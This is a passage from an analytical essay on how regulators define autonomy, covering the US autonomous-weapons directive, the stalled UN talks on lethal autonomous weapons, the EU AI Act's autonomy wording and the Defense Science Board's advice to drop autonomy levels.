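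Most of the difficulty is in the word "select". Suppose an operator fires a homing missile at a group of three warships, and its seeker locks on to one of them. The directive classifies the missile as semi-autonomous because she chose the group. Now suppose she sends a drone to circle over a region for six hours and attack any enemy radar that switches on. The drone is autonomous because she chose a kind of target, but no particular radar or group of radars. Other weapons fall between these cases, searching a slightly wider area than the missile for slightly longer, and at some point it is no longer true that the operator selected the group. A developer could try to avoid the review by describing the target group broadly.

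The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase is vaguer than the definition, but it applies however a weapon is classified. Semi-autonomous weapons can also cause deadly errors. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado, returning from a mission over Iraq, as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. A person approved the engagement, so a rule limited to weapons that engage without approval would not have covered it.

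### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed a wider agreement on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Early on, they disagreed about whether they had to agree on a definition first. Russia submitted a paper in 2018 on how to develop a working definition. Other delegations thought states could describe the weapons' main characteristics and refine the wording once they knew what they wanted to prohibit.

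Some proposed definitions would have made a ban on autonomous weapons cover almost nothing. In a 2018 paper, China listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn and expand its own abilities. British military doctrine had reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so a government could accept a ban on such weapons and still build everything it planned to. These definitions were not much less precise than the American one, but they drew the boundary where it suited states with weapons to protect. Writing them in mathematical notation would not have changed which weapons they covered.

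The experts' later drafts focused more on function, describing roughly a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives much the same description and adds that, as a result, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

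The conference did not settle that question either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. About a hundred countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that a proposal by seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to start treaty negotiations also failed.

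This history suggests that the missing definition was not the main obstacle. The experts agreed on much of the content, but the talks still stalled over whether the rules should be legally binding. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, had failed in much the same way. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* attributed that failure largely to Russia's refusal to commit itself in advance and the American preference for a non-binding text. It also mentioned uncertainty about how far restrictions should reach, partly because AI has civilian as well as military uses. Vagueness may therefore have contributed to the delay, and a government that wants delay can always find another definition to dispute, but a perfect definition would not have given Russia a reason to accept a treaty.

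The convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an example of a more precise legal text. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and ties that condition to a visual acuity below 20/200 in both eyes on an ordinary eye chart. The drafters were able to define the injury they wanted to prevent without a general theory of lasers.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. "Unpredictable" would need a more precise definition, since every weapon sometimes misses. Limits on where a weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target are easier to check. For example, an inspector can find out whether a drone shuts down after ten minutes without deciding how autonomous it is.

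### An Act that hardly uses its own word

The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy to define the AI systems it covers. These are machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, defines this autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 make the condition easy to meet. A system that needs a person to enter all its data can still qualify if it produces the output by itself, and only systems that work entirely by manual human operation fail.

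Nearly every modern program meets that condition, so whether the Act covers a system depends on the rest of the definition, particularly the word "infers". The Act's recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not cover the overnight script that bought seven tickets, even though it worked unattended and cost the company money. It would cover a travel agent built on a language model, even if a person had to approve every click.

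Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on what a system is for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even when a recruiter reads every ranking, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Booking business trips is not on the list, no matter how much an agent spends without supervision. The vagueness of "varying levels of autonomy" in the Act's definition of an AI system therefore does little damage, because few duties depend on how autonomous a system is.

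The level of autonomy matters in at least two places in the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be commensurate with its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An annex also lists a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Neither provides a scale, so a supplier and an inspector could agree about everything a recruitment program does and still disagree about its level. The supplier might call the level low because a recruiter signs every rejection, while the inspector might call it high because she signs 200 an hour, which leaves her 18 seconds for each. Under Article 14, they could instead discuss whether 18 seconds is enough. That question affects the applicants more directly, and the article already allows it because it also refers to risk and context.

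### The advice to drop levels

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. In its report on the role of autonomy in defence systems, the board complained that efforts to define autonomy had led to "a waste of both time and money" as people debated and reconciled rival versions. This is direct testimony, from people with access to the programmes concerned, that vagueness wasted resources. But the board did not ask for a better definition of the levels.

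One reason was that levels direct attention to the computer, when what matters is how the computer and its operators work together. Another was that a level suggests a fixed arrangement for a whole mission. A surveillance drone might take off under a pilot's control, fly to its area by itself, and then prompt an analyst to choose which of two vehicles to follow. If the radio link fails, the drone may have to choose without the analyst. No single number describes that whole flight, and an average would hide the change in control when the link failed.

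The board proposed that designers instead divide decisions between the machine and people, at each stage of a mission and each rank of command, and examine the trade-offs. An engineer could do this for the travel agent by listing the decisions and writing next to each one who makes it. Unlike Barber and Martin's score, the list would show who can block a payment.

Four months after the board gave this advice, the first version of the weapons directive sorted weapons into a few categories by the operator's role and used no numbered scale, although the advice may not have been the reason. In a 2016 study, the board described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that acts within specific boundaries, which is close to the idea of scope. But levels became more common outside the military. J3016 was first published in 2014, and researchers later proposed levels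 for AI agents.

J3016 avoids some of the board's criticism because it classifies the feature in use at a given moment, not the whole car for a whole journey. The criticism applies more strongly to a certificate that gives an AI agent one level for everything it does.

### What the rules have prevented

There is little evidence that any of these definitions has prevented harm. The new driving rules are too recent to have reduced crashes, and there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. The American directive has been in place since 2012, but the public cannot see which weapons its reviews stopped or changed. Even a full list would not show whether the definition mattered, because officials might have rejected a dangerous weapon under another rule.

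China may provide a better test from 2027. Researchers could compare crashes per kilometre in cars with level 2 assistance before and after the new standard takes effect, using cars without such assistance to control for changes in traffic and weather. If crashes fall, they will still have to separate the effect of clearer categories from the effects of better monitoring and stricter liability. They could look at models whose monitoring already met the new standard. The advertising and liability for those cars would change but the equipment would not, so a fall in crashes would suggest that what people had been told about the cars was part of the danger.
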